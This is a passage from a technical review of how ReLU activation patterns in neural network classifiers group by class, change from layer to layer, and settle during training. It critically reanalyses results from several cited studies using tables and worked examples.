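Under a stricter form of grouping, each class would have its own fixed set of codes, so an input's code would identify its class. Chaudhari and Moura (2025), in *ReLU Networks as Random Functions*, tested part of this idea on an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons each, which gives 48-bit codes.

They predicted each digit's codes from the average and covariance of its training images, without running individual images through the network. They treated a digit's images as draws from a normal distribution and calculated the probability that each first-layer neuron would be on. If the probability was far enough from one half, they fixed the neuron in its more likely state; otherwise, they allowed both states. They repeated this in the second and third layers for each combination of earlier bits, with a limit to keep the number of combinations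 manageable. The resulting strings formed the digit's code set. They then measured the share of the digit's test images whose codes were in this set.

| Neuron fixed if its probability of being on is | Lowest share for any digit | Highest share for any digit | Average over digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.4 or above 0.6 | 1% | 16% | 6% |
| below 0.3 or above 0.7 | 12% | 31% | 18% |
| below 0.2 or above 0.8 | 34% | 70% | 44% |
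| below 0.1 or above 0.9 | 63% | 100% | 83% |

The low figures in the first rows are consistent with strong grouping. If each of 20 neurons were independently in its usual state for 90 per cent of a digit's images, all 20 would be in their usual state for only 12 per cent of them. Most of a digit's codes can therefore be close to a typical code without matching it at every reliable neuron. A few mismatches add little to the Hamming distance, but a single one excludes an image from a code set with fixed bits.

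Larger sets include more codes of every kind, which makes the high figures in the last row less impressive. A set containing all 48-bit strings would score 100 per cent for every digit but would not distinguish between digits. Chaudhari and Moura did not report how often one digit's codes fell into another digit's set, so their test measures how much of a class the set covers but not how well it excludes other classes.

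In *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026) collect every code that a network produces for the training images of a class. They describe this set with polynomial equations, so that a code belongs to the set if it satisfies all of them. For the logical function XOR, which has only four inputs, the equations describe the class exactly. They also apply the method to an MNIST network with hidden layers of 64 and 16 neurons, and state that images of the same class tend to have similar codes, but they give no distances or accuracies to support this.

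Nearly unique codes are a serious problem for this approach. Eighty bits allow about 10²⁴ strings, and a new image of a three will often have a string that no training image produced. The equations would then exclude it from the threes, and probably from every other digit. Yerrapati and colleagues prove that the equations stop changing once the training set is large enough. However, the proof relies only on the number of possible strings being finite, so it gives no useful upper bound on the number of images needed.

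The claim that the equations determine the network's prediction has another problem. A class's set is defined in some places by the inputs that truly belong to the class and in others by the inputs the network assigns to it, and the two differ whenever the network makes a mistake. Even with the second definition, two inputs in one linear region share a code but can lie on opposite sides of the boundary between two predicted classes, in which case their code belongs to both sets.

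Exact matching may work better on a single late layer than on the whole network. *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (2022) describes earlier work on fully connected networks in which most training samples of a class shared a layer code in the deeper layers, while almost every sample had its own code in the shallower ones. Samples that share a code in a late layer can still have unique whole-network codes, because their codes differ in earlier layers.

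### Evidence from newer classifiers

*The Sign Code* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent extension of the kNN experiments. They recorded whether each neuron's output was positive or negative in image classifiers with more parameters than needed to fit the training data. kNN on these signs was about as accurate as the full network across different architectures, activation functions and datasets. This extends the 2014 result well beyond small MNIST networks, although the codes cover all the neurons, not just a late layer.

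Göring and colleagues also found that networks generalised well when inputs of the same class had similar codes. When they added a training penalty that disrupted this similarity, accuracy on the training images stayed high but accuracy on test images collapsed. This intervention is stronger evidence that the similarity itself matters than the 2014 dropout experiment, which showed only that better codes accompanied lower error. However, the penalty might also have harmed the network in other ways.

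Yahiaoui and colleagues made a t-SNE map of the channel fractions from one convolutional layer of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and it showed compact clusters that matched the ten classes. The fractions depend only on the on/off bits, so the sizes of the activations cannot explain the clusters. But averaging over positions removes much of the variation between codes, so the full position-by-position codes might cluster less clearly.

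Their method for detecting unfamiliar images divides the training images of each class into clusters by their channel fractions, then records the range of activations in each cluster. By default, the number of clusters is the square root of the number of training images in the class, or about 70 for a CIFAR-10 class with 5,000 images. With their preferred clustering method, detection on CIFAR-10 improved as the number of clusters increased. A class in a late layer may therefore consist of many smaller groups, though the improvement could also come from drawing tighter boundaries around the data.

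Neither of these studies reports a table of average within-class and between-class Hamming distances. The nearest equivalent for a large modern network is by Jamil and colleagues (2023), who follow the distances from layer to layer in ResNet-50 for pairs of ImageNet classes.

### True class or predicted class?

The true and predicted classes are the same for most test images, so accuracy figures and average distances reveal little about whether the codes group by true or predicted class. In the ReLU network of Srivastava and colleagues, only the 161 misclassified digits can show which.

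The codes of at least some misclassified digits group with the predicted class. On the t-SNE maps, several of these digits lie in the cluster of the wrong class, including fours that the network classified as nines. Srivastava and colleagues interpret these cases as the network selecting the wrong subnetwork for the image. The error counts are consistent with codes following the prediction. If the codes of misclassified digits had generally stayed near their true class, kNN would have corrected many of the network's mistakes. It could then have ended up near 161 errors only by making a similar number of new ones. The totals cannot rule that out, because they do not show whether kNN and the network misclassified the same digits.

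The way the network computes its prediction also makes this result likely. The class scores depend only on the activations of the penultimate layer, so when the network classifies a four as a nine, those activations must produce the highest score for nine. The simplest way to get that score is for many of the neurons that are usually on for nines to be on. But the sizes of the activations also matter, so a few strongly active neurons could produce the wrong prediction while most of the code still resembled that of a four.

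A misclassified input can also fall between its true class and the predicted one, as in a single example from *Coloring the Black Box* (2019), where a classifier labelled a handwritten six as a four. The six activated both the neurons typical of sixes and those typical of fours, and it lay about halfway between the two clusters on a map of hidden activations.

Incorrect training labels also separate an image's content from its assigned class. He and colleagues randomly relabelled 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the MNIST training images and trained networks with one hidden layer on them. The codes still grouped by digit, though less well, and He and colleagues concluded that the structure of the images can drive the organisation of the codes. However, they reported accuracy on test images, so the experiment does not show whether a training image of a seven labelled as a two had a code that grouped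 with the sevens or the twos.

One could settle the question with little more than the data from these studies by comparing each misclassified image's average Hamming distance to correctly classified images of its true class with its average distance to those of its predicted class. None of the studies reports this comparison. As a precaution, Yahiaoui and colleagues suggest leaving out images that the network misclassified or classified with low confidence when sorting codes by true class before clustering them.

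## How distances between codes change from layer to layer

Images are only loosely grouped by class when they enter a network, but their codes are tightly grouped by the last layers. Several studies from 2020 to 2023 measured how the grouping changes in between. In fully connected networks, the first layer has almost as many codes as there are images, and the last layer can have only one or two common codes per class. In ResNet-50, the only large network in these studies, grouping improved overall but got worse at several points.

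### Fewer codes, better grouping

He et al. trained networks with five hidden layers of 40 neurons on CIFAR-10 and tested each layer's code separately. The first layer's codes were almost all unique, but kNN, K-Means and logistic regression classified images relatively poorly from them. In later layers, more images shared a code and the three methods became more accurate. They were about as accurate with the last layer's 40 bits as with all 200 bits.

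Images would share codes more often in deeper layers even if the network were untrained, so more sharing does not by itself mean better grouping. A wide layer of random ReLU neurons without biases reduces the angle between any two inputs. Two images that start 60° apart are only about 39° apart after four such layers. By the angle rule, a neuron separates them with probability 0.33 in the first layer and 0.22 in the fifth. Identical codes on 40 neurons are therefore more than 600 times as likely in the fifth layer. Random layers shrink all angles without changing their order, so an image keeps the same nearest neighbours, apart from random variation. This makes the rise in kNN accuracy better evidence that training groups the classes.

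He et al. also joined the codes of several layers. Adding layers necessarily lowered the redundancy ratio, because two images share a joined code only if their codes match in every layer. Classification improved when they added later layers to the first, but not when they added earlier layers to the last.

For kNN, the likely reason is that Hamming distances add up across layers, so each layer counts in proportion to its width. Four-fifths of the 200 bits come from layers that group the classes less well than the last one. The imbalance is greater in ResNet-50, where the first four ReLU layers account for half of the bits and the last three for less than 5 per cent, so a distance over the whole network mostly reflects the early layers. kNN can still classify accurately with such distances, as Göring and colleagues found when they used the signs of all neurons.

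### Neurons that respond to whole classes

A late layer can have very few codes if each of its neurons responds the same way to all images of a class. In *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers*, Davel, Theunissen and colleagues (2020) measured how often each neuron fired for each digit in an MNIST network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons. In the first two layers, most neurons were on for some images of several digits. Deeper in the network, each neuron was on for either virtually all images of any given digit or none of them. Davel and colleagues therefore describe each neuron as a binary classifier that divides the training images into those that turn it on and those that do not.

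One experiment measured how much each layer's pattern of on and off neurons reveals about the class by building a classifier from the layer's firing rates. For a new image, the classifier computes a score for each class. It takes each neuron's firing rate in that class if the neuron is on, or one minus that rate if it is off, and multiplies these numbers together and by the class's overall frequency. It then picks the class with the highest score. In the later layers of a six-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing in ten classes), this classifier was about as accurate as the network itself. In the first layer, a version that also used the sizes of the activations did better.

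Davel and colleagues used perplexity to measure how much images of the same class share codes. The perplexity of a class is exp(−Σ s ln s), where s is the share of the class's images that have a given code and the sum is over all codes. It ranges from 1, when all the images have the same code, to the number of images, when each has its own. On the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST test sets, which have about 1,000 images per class, the average perplexity in sufficiently wide and deep networks was almost 1,000 in the first two layers and very close to 1 in the late layers. It fell more sharply in wider networks, and more gradually on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST.

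Perplexity gives little weight to rare codes. If 900 of 1,000 images share one code and the other 100 each have their own, the class has 101 codes but a perplexity of only 2.2. Perplexity is also calculated separately for each class, so it would be 1 even in a layer that gave every image of every class the same code. Low perplexity therefore does not prove that codes differ between classes, although Davel and colleagues describe the codes as fully class-specific.

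In *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs*, Mouton and Davel (2022) trained networks until they classified all 55,000 MNIST training images correctly, then counted the distinct codes in each layer. They also fitted a decision tree to each layer's codes. The tree classifies an image by checking one bit of its code at a time. The table gives averages over three training runs of a network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons each, with redundancy ratios calculated from the average counts.

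| Layer | Distinct codes | Redundancy ratio | Codes with at least 1,000 images | Test accuracy of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54,739 | 0.005 | 0 | 89.60% |
| 2 | 52,265 | 0.050 | 0 | 95.67% |
| 3 | 26,357 | 0.521 | 0 | 97.47% |
| 4 | 5,236 | 0.905 | 10 | 97.77% |
| 5 | 900 | 0.984 | 14 | 97.85% |
| 6 | 342 | 0.994 | 17 | 97.84% |
| 8 | 138 | 0.997 | 17 | 97.85% |
| 10 | 196 | 0.996 | 15 | 97.81% |

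The first layer alone gives almost every image its own code, so almost all the whole-network codes must be unique too. The last layer, however, produces only 196 codes for all 55,000 images. About 15 of these cover at least 1,000 images each, which is one or two per digit. Mouton and Davel trained a tree on just those 15 codes, and it still classified 95.75 per cent of test images correctly.

Most of the gain in accuracy came before most of the drop in the number of codes. By layer 3, the tree was within 0.4 points of its best accuracy, although the images still had more than 26,000 codes. Over the next five layers, the number of codes fell by a factor of about 190, and accuracy barely changed. The trees did become much simpler, going from 184 checks in total at layer 3 to nine each at layers 7 to 10, the fewest that can separate ten classes.

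Mouton and Davel also looked for codes that occurred in more than one class. They found none at any layer of the 100-neuron MNIST networks. In networks with only 20 neurons per layer, they found many in the first layer and very few in the last. Twenty bits allow over a million codes, so a shortage of codes did not cause this overlap. In the fifth layer of one of these smaller networks, four unusual fives had the same code as 3,221 threes. Since these networks classified every training image correctly, the sizes of the activations must have distinguished the fives from the threes.

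Such extreme sharing may not be typical of modern convolutional classifiers. Davel and colleagues found that noise in training generally raised perplexity and made neurons less all-or-none. One source of this noise was batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's pre-activations using the current batch of images. WideResNet normally uses batch normalisation, which may partly explain why its firing rates for deer photographs did not concentrate near 0 and 1 in *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations*. No one seems to have repeated Mouton and Davel's counts on a large convolutional network.

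### Two classes at a time in ResNet-50

Jamil and colleagues compared pairs of ImageNet classes, such as tench (a freshwater fish) and thunder snake, at each of the 17 ReLU layers of ResNet-50. At each layer they kept the 1,000 bits that scored highest in a chi-square test on the labelled training images of the two classes. They computed similarities between the test images, 50 per class, from the Hamming distances on those bits, and used the Fiedler vector to split the images into two groups.

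The chi-square score is high for a bit that is on much more often in one class than in the other. For two equally large classes with firing rates p and q, the score in scikit-learn, whose selection tool the study used, is proportional to (p − q)²/(p + q). The numerator is the amount by which the bit increases the gap between the between-class and within-class distances. The test therefore favours bits that already separate the classes and, among those, bits that are rarely on.

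Even on these bits, the split can fail to recover well-separated classes. Suppose two tench have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, as do two snakes, and each tench has a similarity of 0.4 to each snake. The Fiedler vector is then (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates the species. Adding a fifth image with a similarity of 0.3 to all the others changes the vector to (−1, −1, −1, −1, 4), which separates the fifth image from the other four. In this simplified case, an outlier splits off whenever it is less similar to the other images than the two classes are to each other.

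| Layer | Overall accuracy | Tench | Thunder snake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 24% | 96% |
| 2 | 69% | 54% | 84% |
| 4 | 52% | 4% | 100% |
| 7 | 83% | 82% | 84% |
| 8 | 59% | 18% | 100% |
| 10 | 90% | 86% | 94% |
| 14 | 73% | 46% | 100% |
| 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 17 | 99% | 98% | 100% |

Jamil and colleagues conclude that accuracy generally rises with depth. The overall trend supports this, but accuracy fell sharply at several layers, and almost all the errors were tench grouped with the snakes. At layer 4, one group contained two tench, and the other contained the remaining 48 tench and all 50 snakes. Two outlying photographs could produce this result, so the distances at layer 4 may still have carried information about class even though accuracy was only 52 per cent.

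With 50 test images per class, each image changes its class's accuracy by two points, so small differences between layers mean little. The drop from 90 per cent at layer 10 to 73 per cent at layer 14 is larger, with 20 fewer tench in the correct group, but when a split depends on a few outliers, many images can change groups at once. With another 50 photographs of each species, the dips might appear at different layers.

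The low points at layers 4, 8 and 14 fall at the ends of the network's stages, which are runs of layers with codes of equal length. Jamil and colleagues do not discuss this pattern. It may arise because each block within a stage adds its input, which is never negative, to its result before applying the ReLU. Neurons that are on would then tend to stay on, and firing rates could rise through the stage until fewer bits distinguish the classes. The pattern could also be a coincidence, since it comes from only one pair of classes.

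Accuracy again generally rose with depth for three more pairs tested at layers 1, 5, 10 and 17: Rhodesian ridgeback and monarch butterfly, tench and goldfish, and thunder snake and ringneck snake. It was slightly lower for the two snakes than for the other pairs.

### Comparing distances across layers

Jamil and colleagues also displayed the distances at each layer as a matrix. They observed that the two classes became more similar in layers 2 to 6 and later moved apart. Comparing raw distances across layers is risky because the distances also depend on how often the neurons are on.

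If every neuron in a layer has firing rate p, two unrelated codes from that layer differ in a fraction 2p(1 − p) of their bits on average. When the firing rate falls from 0.5 in one layer to 0.1 in the next, the average distance falls from 0.5 to 0.18, even if the codes have no class structure.

The baseline that corrects for this is the average of 2p(1 − p) over the layer's neurons, where p is each neuron's own firing rate. It equals the average distance between the codes of two random inputs, regardless of their classes. The layer's average firing rate is not enough to calculate it. If half the neurons are always on and half are always off, the average rate is 0.5 but every distance is 0.

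A simple way to compare layers is to divide the between-class distance by the within-class distance. The ratio is 1 if class makes no difference to the distances and higher if the codes group by class. In the three invented layers below, every neuron has the same pair of firing rates, one for each of two classes.

| Layer | Firing rates in the two classes | Average within-class distance | Between-class distance | Ratio |
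|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.455 | 0.545 | 1.20 |
| Y | 0.15 and 0.05 | 0.175 | 0.185 | 1.06 |
| Z | 0.20 and 0 | 0.160 | 0.200 | 1.25 |

Within-class distance alone can mislead. It is much smaller in Y than in X, but Y's classes are harder to tell apart. It is similar in Y and Z, but Z groups the classes much more strongly. The difference between the between-class and within-class distances can also mislead. It is 0.09 in X and only 0.04 in Z, but Z has the higher ratio because all its distances are small.

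The ratio is unstable in a late layer where almost every image of a class has the same code, because the within-class distance is close to 0 and a few differing bits can change the ratio enormously. The ratio can also be low even when classification is accurate. In the earlier example of a 1,000-neuron layer with average distances of 460 and 396 bits, the ratio is only 1.16, but kNN would make almost no errors. It therefore makes sense to report the ratio together with kNN accuracy, and to calculate both for an untrained network too. None of the layer-by-layer studies reports this ratio.

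Their accuracy figures do not need this correction for scale, which matters only when comparing raw distances between layers. Multiplying every distance in a layer by the same number changes neither the order of an image's neighbours nor the Fiedler vector, so kNN accuracy and the split of tench and snakes stay the same.

### When distance shrinks along a straight line

Within a single network, a smaller Hamming distance between codes does not always mean that the inputs are closer together. As an input moves away from an image in a straight line, its first-layer code never gets closer to the image's code, because the line crosses each first-layer neuron's boundary at most once. Deeper neurons can switch on and then off again along the line, so their codes can become more similar as the inputs move apart. Lewandowski and colleagues (2025) call this *space folding* in *On Space Folds of ReLU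 Neural Networks*.

The XOR task shows why this can help a classifier. Its four inputs are the corners of a square, with opposite corners in the same class. A straight line through the square either cuts off one corner or leaves two neighbouring corners on each side. If it cuts off one corner, it separates one of the two same-class pairs and two of the four different-class pairs. If it leaves two on each side, it separates both same-class pairs and again two of the four different-class pairs. The average distance between same-class corners in a first-layer code can therefore never be smaller than the average between different-class corners, however many neurons the layer has. (The firing-rate identity still holds, because it also counts each corner's distance of 0 from itself.)

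One neuron in a second layer is enough to group the classes. In this example, the first layer has two neurons with pre-activations x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1, and outputs a₁ and a₂. The second layer has one neuron with pre-activation a₁ − 2a₂ − 0.5. The table shows how the code changes along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

| Point | First-layer code | Second-layer code | Distance from the code at (0, 0) |
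|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 00 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.125, 0.125) | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.375, 0.375) | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| (0.625, 0.625) | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 11 | 0 | 2 |

The whole-network distance rises to 3, then falls to 2 because the second-layer neuron switches off again. That neuron is off at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and on at the other two corners, so its bit alone identifies the class.

Lewandowski and colleagues measure folding along a path as 1 − r₁/r₂, where r₁ is the greatest Hamming distance reached from the starting code and r₂ is the total number of bit changes. On the diagonal above, r₁ is 3 and r₂ is 4, which gives 0.25. The measure is 0 exactly when no neuron switches more than once.

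The measure can change when a path is reversed. *The Space Between*, a 2025 follow-up by the same group, gives the example of the path 000, 111, 001. It has five bit changes and a greatest distance from the start of 3, so the measure is 0.4. In reverse, the greatest distance is 2 and the measure is 0.6. *The Space Between* also states that the measure is 0 whenever the distance from the start never decreases, but this holds only if neurons switch one at a time. On the path 000, 100, 010, the distance never decreases, yet the first neuron switches twice and the measure is 2/3.

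In their main experiments, Lewandowski and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on MNIST and followed straight paths between test images. In a network with two layers of 30 neurons, 35 per cent of the paths between digits folded, and in one with three layers of 20 neurons, 44 per cent did. With ten times as many neurons per layer, the shares rose to 97 and 99 per cent. Because the researchers checked the codes only at sampled points, they could have missed neurons that switched twice between neighbouring points.

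The larger networks may fold more paths because they have more neurons, even if each neuron is no more prone to folding. If each of the 30 second-layer neurons in the first network had the same independent chance of switching more than once, a chance of about 1.4 per cent would fold 35 per cent of the paths. With 300 such neurons, about 99 per cent would fold, close to the 97 per cent observed.

Lewandowski and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.987 between depth and the typical amount of folding in networks with 60 neurons in total. This figure comes from the best of five random seeds, and even with that seed the ten-layer network reached only about 85 per cent validation accuracy. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that folding helps networks generalise. *The Space Between* proposes but does not try rewarding folding during training, which would test the idea more directly.

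Because of folding, two images of a seven can have similar codes even when an equal blend of their pixels has a quite different code. The Hamming distance between codes measures how differently the network's neurons respond to two inputs, not how far one image must change to become the other. A group of similar codes can therefore come from several separate parts of the input space.

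## How the grouping develops during training

As a classifier trains, each input's code changes less and less, and the codes of same-class inputs become more similar relative to the codes of other inputs. Neither trend implies the other, though studies often treat the first as evidence of the second. If a neuron reversed its state for every input at once, every code would change by one bit, but the distances between codes would stay the same. Codes also stay fixed when a network isn't being trained, whether or not they group by class.

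A small number of flips can also create strong grouping. In the earlier example, 100 of the layer's 1,000 neurons were on for 90 per cent of one class and 10 per cent of the other. If those neurons had started at 50 per cent in both classes, each would have had to change state for at least 40 per cent of the inputs. Those flips could make up as little as 4 per cent of the layer's bits, so a flip rate of 4 per cent could be noise or account for all the grouping.

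### Grouping improves over many epochs

He et al. tracked the grouping during training in networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The MNIST networks had one hidden layer of 40, 50 or 60 neurons and were trained for 2,000 epochs. The CIFAR-10 networks had five hidden layers of 10, 20, 40 or 80 neurons each and were trained for 200 epochs. At a series of checkpoints, they computed the redundancy ratio and the test accuracy of kNN, K-Means and logistic regression on the codes. Accuracy rose with training for all three methods, and the redundancy ratio fell. Individual layers of a CIFAR-10 network showed much the same trends, except that the first layer's redundancy ratio was almost always zero.

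The reported total of 810 models probably counts each checkpoint as a model, since 15 MNIST runs with 14 checkpoints each and 40 CIFAR-10 runs with 15 each make exactly 810. The evidence would then come from 55 separate training runs, which is still a good number for networks this small.

The earliest listed checkpoint is the end of epoch 1. By then an MNIST network had received about 470 weight updates and a CIFAR-10 network about 780. The curves show that grouping keeps improving long after the first epoch, but not how much of it appeared during that epoch.

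### Why redundancy can fall from a starting point near zero

He et al. report that redundancy falls steadily during training, but also that it is almost zero in untrained MNIST networks. These statements seem to conflict, because a ratio that starts near zero can hardly fall.

The results may differ because of when the checkpoints were taken. If the falling curve starts at the end of epoch 1, it omits any change during that epoch. The ratio could rise during the first few hundred updates, as training pushes different images into the same codes, and then fall as further training separates those images.

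Another experiment by He and colleagues confirms that training can make codes coincide. They trained networks on samples of different sizes, from 10 images upwards, and measured training time in updates so that larger samples would not mean longer training. The redundancy ratio was high for the smallest samples and fell to near zero as the sample grew. The MNIST networks in this experiment had the same widths as the untrained networks whose ratio was near zero, so training on a few images had evidently merged codes that would have differed under random weights.

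There is also direct evidence that codes are lost early in training, though from a different kind of network. In *Studying the Evolution of Neural Activation Patterns During Training*, Hartmann, Franzen and Brodehl (2021) counted the distinct codes in each layer of several convolutional networks after every update on CIFAR-10. They read one code at each image position. In one plain network, the untrained layers had up to 22 million distinct codes each, but after a single update no layer had more than about 3 million. Hanin and Rolnick's region counts on MNIST also dipped, though far less sharply, and then recovered.

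This account would be easy to check by measuring the redundancy ratio every few updates during the first epoch. He and colleagues did not report these measurements or the ratio for an untrained network on CIFAR-10.

### How quickly individual codes settle

Srivastava and colleagues measured the flip rate between consecutive epochs for one layer in one of their MNIST networks. It started at about 20 per cent, fell below 5 per cent after about three epochs, and kept falling. Each epoch had 500 updates, so most of the drop took about 1,500 updates.

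How much a 20 per cent flip rate changes the codes depends on the neurons' firing rates, which the paper does not report. If every neuron were on for half of the images, much of each code would stay intact. With firing rates of 11 per cent, the codes could be completely replaced, because even unrelated codes would differ in only about 20 per cent of their bits.

Even at a low flip rate, changes can add up. If 4 per cent of the bits flipped in every epoch, independently of earlier flips, about 28 per cent of a code's bits would differ from their original values after ten epochs. If the same few neurons switched back and forth, the difference would stay at a few per cent. Comparing each code with its final version, as well as with the previous epoch's, would distinguish the two cases.

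Srivastava and colleagues conclude from the flip curve that the network organises its subnetworks in a brief early phase, so that similar examples use similar subnetworks, and then mainly fine-tunes them. The curve supports the claim that most reassignment happens early. It cannot show when similar examples came to have similar codes, because it compares each image's code only with the same image's earlier code. Their t-SNE maps compare different images, but only before and after training.

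Other results suggest that grouping continues to improve in the quiet phase. In their dropout experiment, Srivastava and colleagues found that kNN on codes kept improving with further training, and He and colleagues found gains over hundreds of epochs. Both studied different networks from the one with the flip curve, so their results do not prove that codes in any one network became better grouped while hardly changing, but the 4 per cent example shows that this is possible.

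### Flips compared with weight updates

Pérez-Corral and colleagues asked whether codes settle before weights do. They call their proposal the regime change hypothesis. It holds that training first fixes which neurons are on for which inputs, and then mostly refines the weights while the codes stay nearly constant. They computed the flip rate after every training batch i as

Δaᵢ = (1/L) Σₗ (1/(|S| nₗ)) Σₓ ‖actₗ(x; wᵢ) − actₗ(x; wᵢ₋₁)‖₁.

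In this formula, L is the number of layers, nₗ is the number of neurons in layer l, S is a fixed set of validation images, and actₗ(x; wᵢ) is the layer code of image x after batch i. The double bars denote the number of bits that changed. S has a fifth as many images as a batch, so with batches of 128 it would contain about 26. The corresponding measure for the weights is the average absolute change per parameter, Δwᵢ = ‖wᵢ − wᵢ₋₁‖₁/p, where p is the number of parameters.

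The curves for weight updates and code flips were each smoothed and rescaled so that the 0.5th percentile over the run became 0 and the 99.5th became 1. Dividing the mean height of the rescaled weight curve by that of the rescaled code curve gives a ratio above 1 when flips are more concentrated in a small part of the run than large weight updates are.

Across 18 pairs of a model and a dataset, the ratio averaged 3.85. The table shows seven of them.

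| Model and dataset | Mean for weights | Mean for codes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Fully connected, Adult (census data) | 0.32 | 0.30 | 1.07 |
| LeNet5, MNIST | 0.63 | 0.20 | 3.15 |
| ResNet34, CIFAR-100 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 1.12 |
| EfficientNetB0, CIFAR-100 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 3.2 |
| ViT-B16, CIFAR-100 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 11 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.97 | 0.08 | 12 |

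The average ratio is about 1.0 for the four fully connected networks, 2.5 for the seven convolutional ones and 6.8 for the seven Transformers. The median over all 18 pairs is 2.7. Pérez-Corral and colleagues treat the MNIST network as the only exception, because only its ratio is below 1, and attribute its low ratio to large fluctuations in the codes during the first batches. But the other three fully connected networks have ratios of only 1.05 to 1.23, and the two ResNet34 ratios are 1.12 and 1.3. The evidence that codes settle early is therefore weakest for fully connected networks, which supply much of the evidence on class grouping.

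The MNIST result is compatible with the flip curve of Srivastava and colleagues, whose network showed a quick fall in flips in absolute terms. A ratio of 0.71 means only that flips were more spread out over the run than weight changes were, when each is measured on its own scale.

### Why the ratio is not a time

Rescaling removes the actual size of the changes. A network whose flip rate falls from 10 to 2 per cent per batch gets the same rescaled curve as one whose rate falls from 0.1 to 0.02 per cent, if the two original curves have the same shape. Both end at 0 on the new scale, although 2 per cent of the first network's bits are still changing with every batch.

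Taking the mean then removes the timing. Suppose one network's flips stay near the top of the scale for the first fifth of the run and near the bottom for the rest. Its mean is about 0.2, and its codes settle a fifth of the way through. Another network's flips could stay near 0.2 throughout, apart from a brief spike and a brief dip that set the ends of the scale. Its mean would be the same, but its codes would never settle. Pérez-Corral and colleagues acknowledge in their methods that the figures are relative measures of cumulative change, not stabilisation times, although they write in their abstract that flips decay "3 times earlier" than weight updates.

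The ratio also depends on how weight updates behave. All the runs used a fixed learning rate, which scales each update. The seven Transformers used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so updates do not necessarily shrink as the network improves. In the GPT-2 run the mean for weights was 0.97, so updates stayed close to their largest size almost throughout, which partly explains the ratio of 12. A schedule that reduced the learning rate would shrink the late updates and could lower the ratio even if the early flips were identical. The Transformer comparison is also uneven, because the weight measure covers all parameters while the codes cover only the feed-forward blocks.

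Pérez-Corral and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain why flips depend on update size. For almost every choice of weights and almost every input, a small enough change in the weights leaves the input's code intact. The proof uses the fact that each pre-activation varies continuously with the weights, so one that isn't exactly zero can move a little without changing sign. The code stays the same if every pre-activation moves by less than the smallest one's distance from zero. That distance differs from input to input, and among thousands of inputs and neurons some pre-activations will be very close to zero. Flips become rare when updates shrink or when pre-activations move away from zero, but the theorem does not guarantee that either will happen during training.

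A network can reach a low loss without its codes settling. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) analyses training at large learning rates, where the loss can oscillate as it falls. In an experiment on a two-class version of MNIST, some images' codes kept switching late in training even though the loss converged at about the rate the theory predicted. While every code and the output weights stay fixed, training the hidden weights is an ordinary logistic regression problem. Each switch gives an image a different set of features, which changes the problem. The experiment used a simple network on an easy task.

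### Which layers settle first

Hartmann and colleagues compared each layer's codes during training with the same layer's codes at the end of training. They used four 20-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10. ResNet-20 has skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. PyramidNet-20 also has them, and its number of filters grows gradually from layer to layer. ConvNet-20 is ResNet-20 without the skip connections. ToyNet-20 also lacks them and has 32 filters in every layer.

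The researchers read a code with one bit per filter at each position and counted how often each code occurred over the whole training set. To compare two points in training, they took the smaller and larger of each code's two counts, then divided the sum of the smaller counts by the sum of the larger ones. This similarity is 1 if every code occurs equally often at both points and 0 if no code occurs at both. A similarity of 0.5 means that two-thirds of the codes match, because the sum of the larger counts includes the unmatched codes from both points.

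In ConvNet-20, the early layers reached their final codes sooner. After the learning rate fell by a factor of ten halfway through the 200 epochs, the similarity rose sharply within a few steps.

| Layers | Filters | Similarity before the drop in learning rate | Similarity soon after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 16 | about 50% | about 97% |
| Second block | 32 | about 17% | about 60% |
| Last block | 64 | 6–7% | about 30% |

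The first block reached 50 per cent within a few epochs, while the last block had gained only about a percentage point by epoch 100. All the layers necessarily reached 100 per cent at the end, because the comparison is with the final network.

The early layers' lead comes partly from their shorter codes. If each bit had a 2 per cent chance of differing from its final value, 72 per cent of 16-bit codes would match their final versions exactly, but only 27 per cent of 64-bit codes would. The first block would then appear more settled even though its bits were no more stable. Sixteen bits also allow only 65,536 codes for about 51 million image positions, so many positions could exchange codes without changing the counts. ToyNet-20 would allow a fairer comparison because its codes are all the same length, but Hartmann and colleagues do not report its similarity to the final network. Measuring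 how often individual bits flip in each layer would avoid both problems.

In most of the networks tested, the layers converged in order from early to late. In PyramidNet-20 they converged at more similar rates, except for the last layer. FixUp, a way of initialising and training residual networks without batch normalisation, brought six of the layers close to their final codes much earlier than the other methods did.

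The learning rate strongly affected these results. When the rate repeatedly rose and fell, similarity to the final codes rose whenever the rate was low and dropped whenever it was high. With a single long cycle, convergence started very late and was then fast and nearly uniform across layers. The timing therefore depends partly on the chosen learning rate schedule, so it is risky to treat a sudden fall in flips as the moment when the network has learned its classes.

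### Entropy with and without skip connections

Hartmann and colleagues also measured how evenly each layer spread the image positions over codes, using the entropy −Σ s log₂ s, where s is the share of positions with a given code. (Their printed formula divides by the number of possible codes instead of the number of observed positions, which appears to be a slip.) The perplexity that Davel and colleagues calculated is 2 raised to this entropy, but for one class at a time instead of all classes together. Dividing a layer's entropy by its highest possible value gives relative entropy, which runs from 0 to 1.

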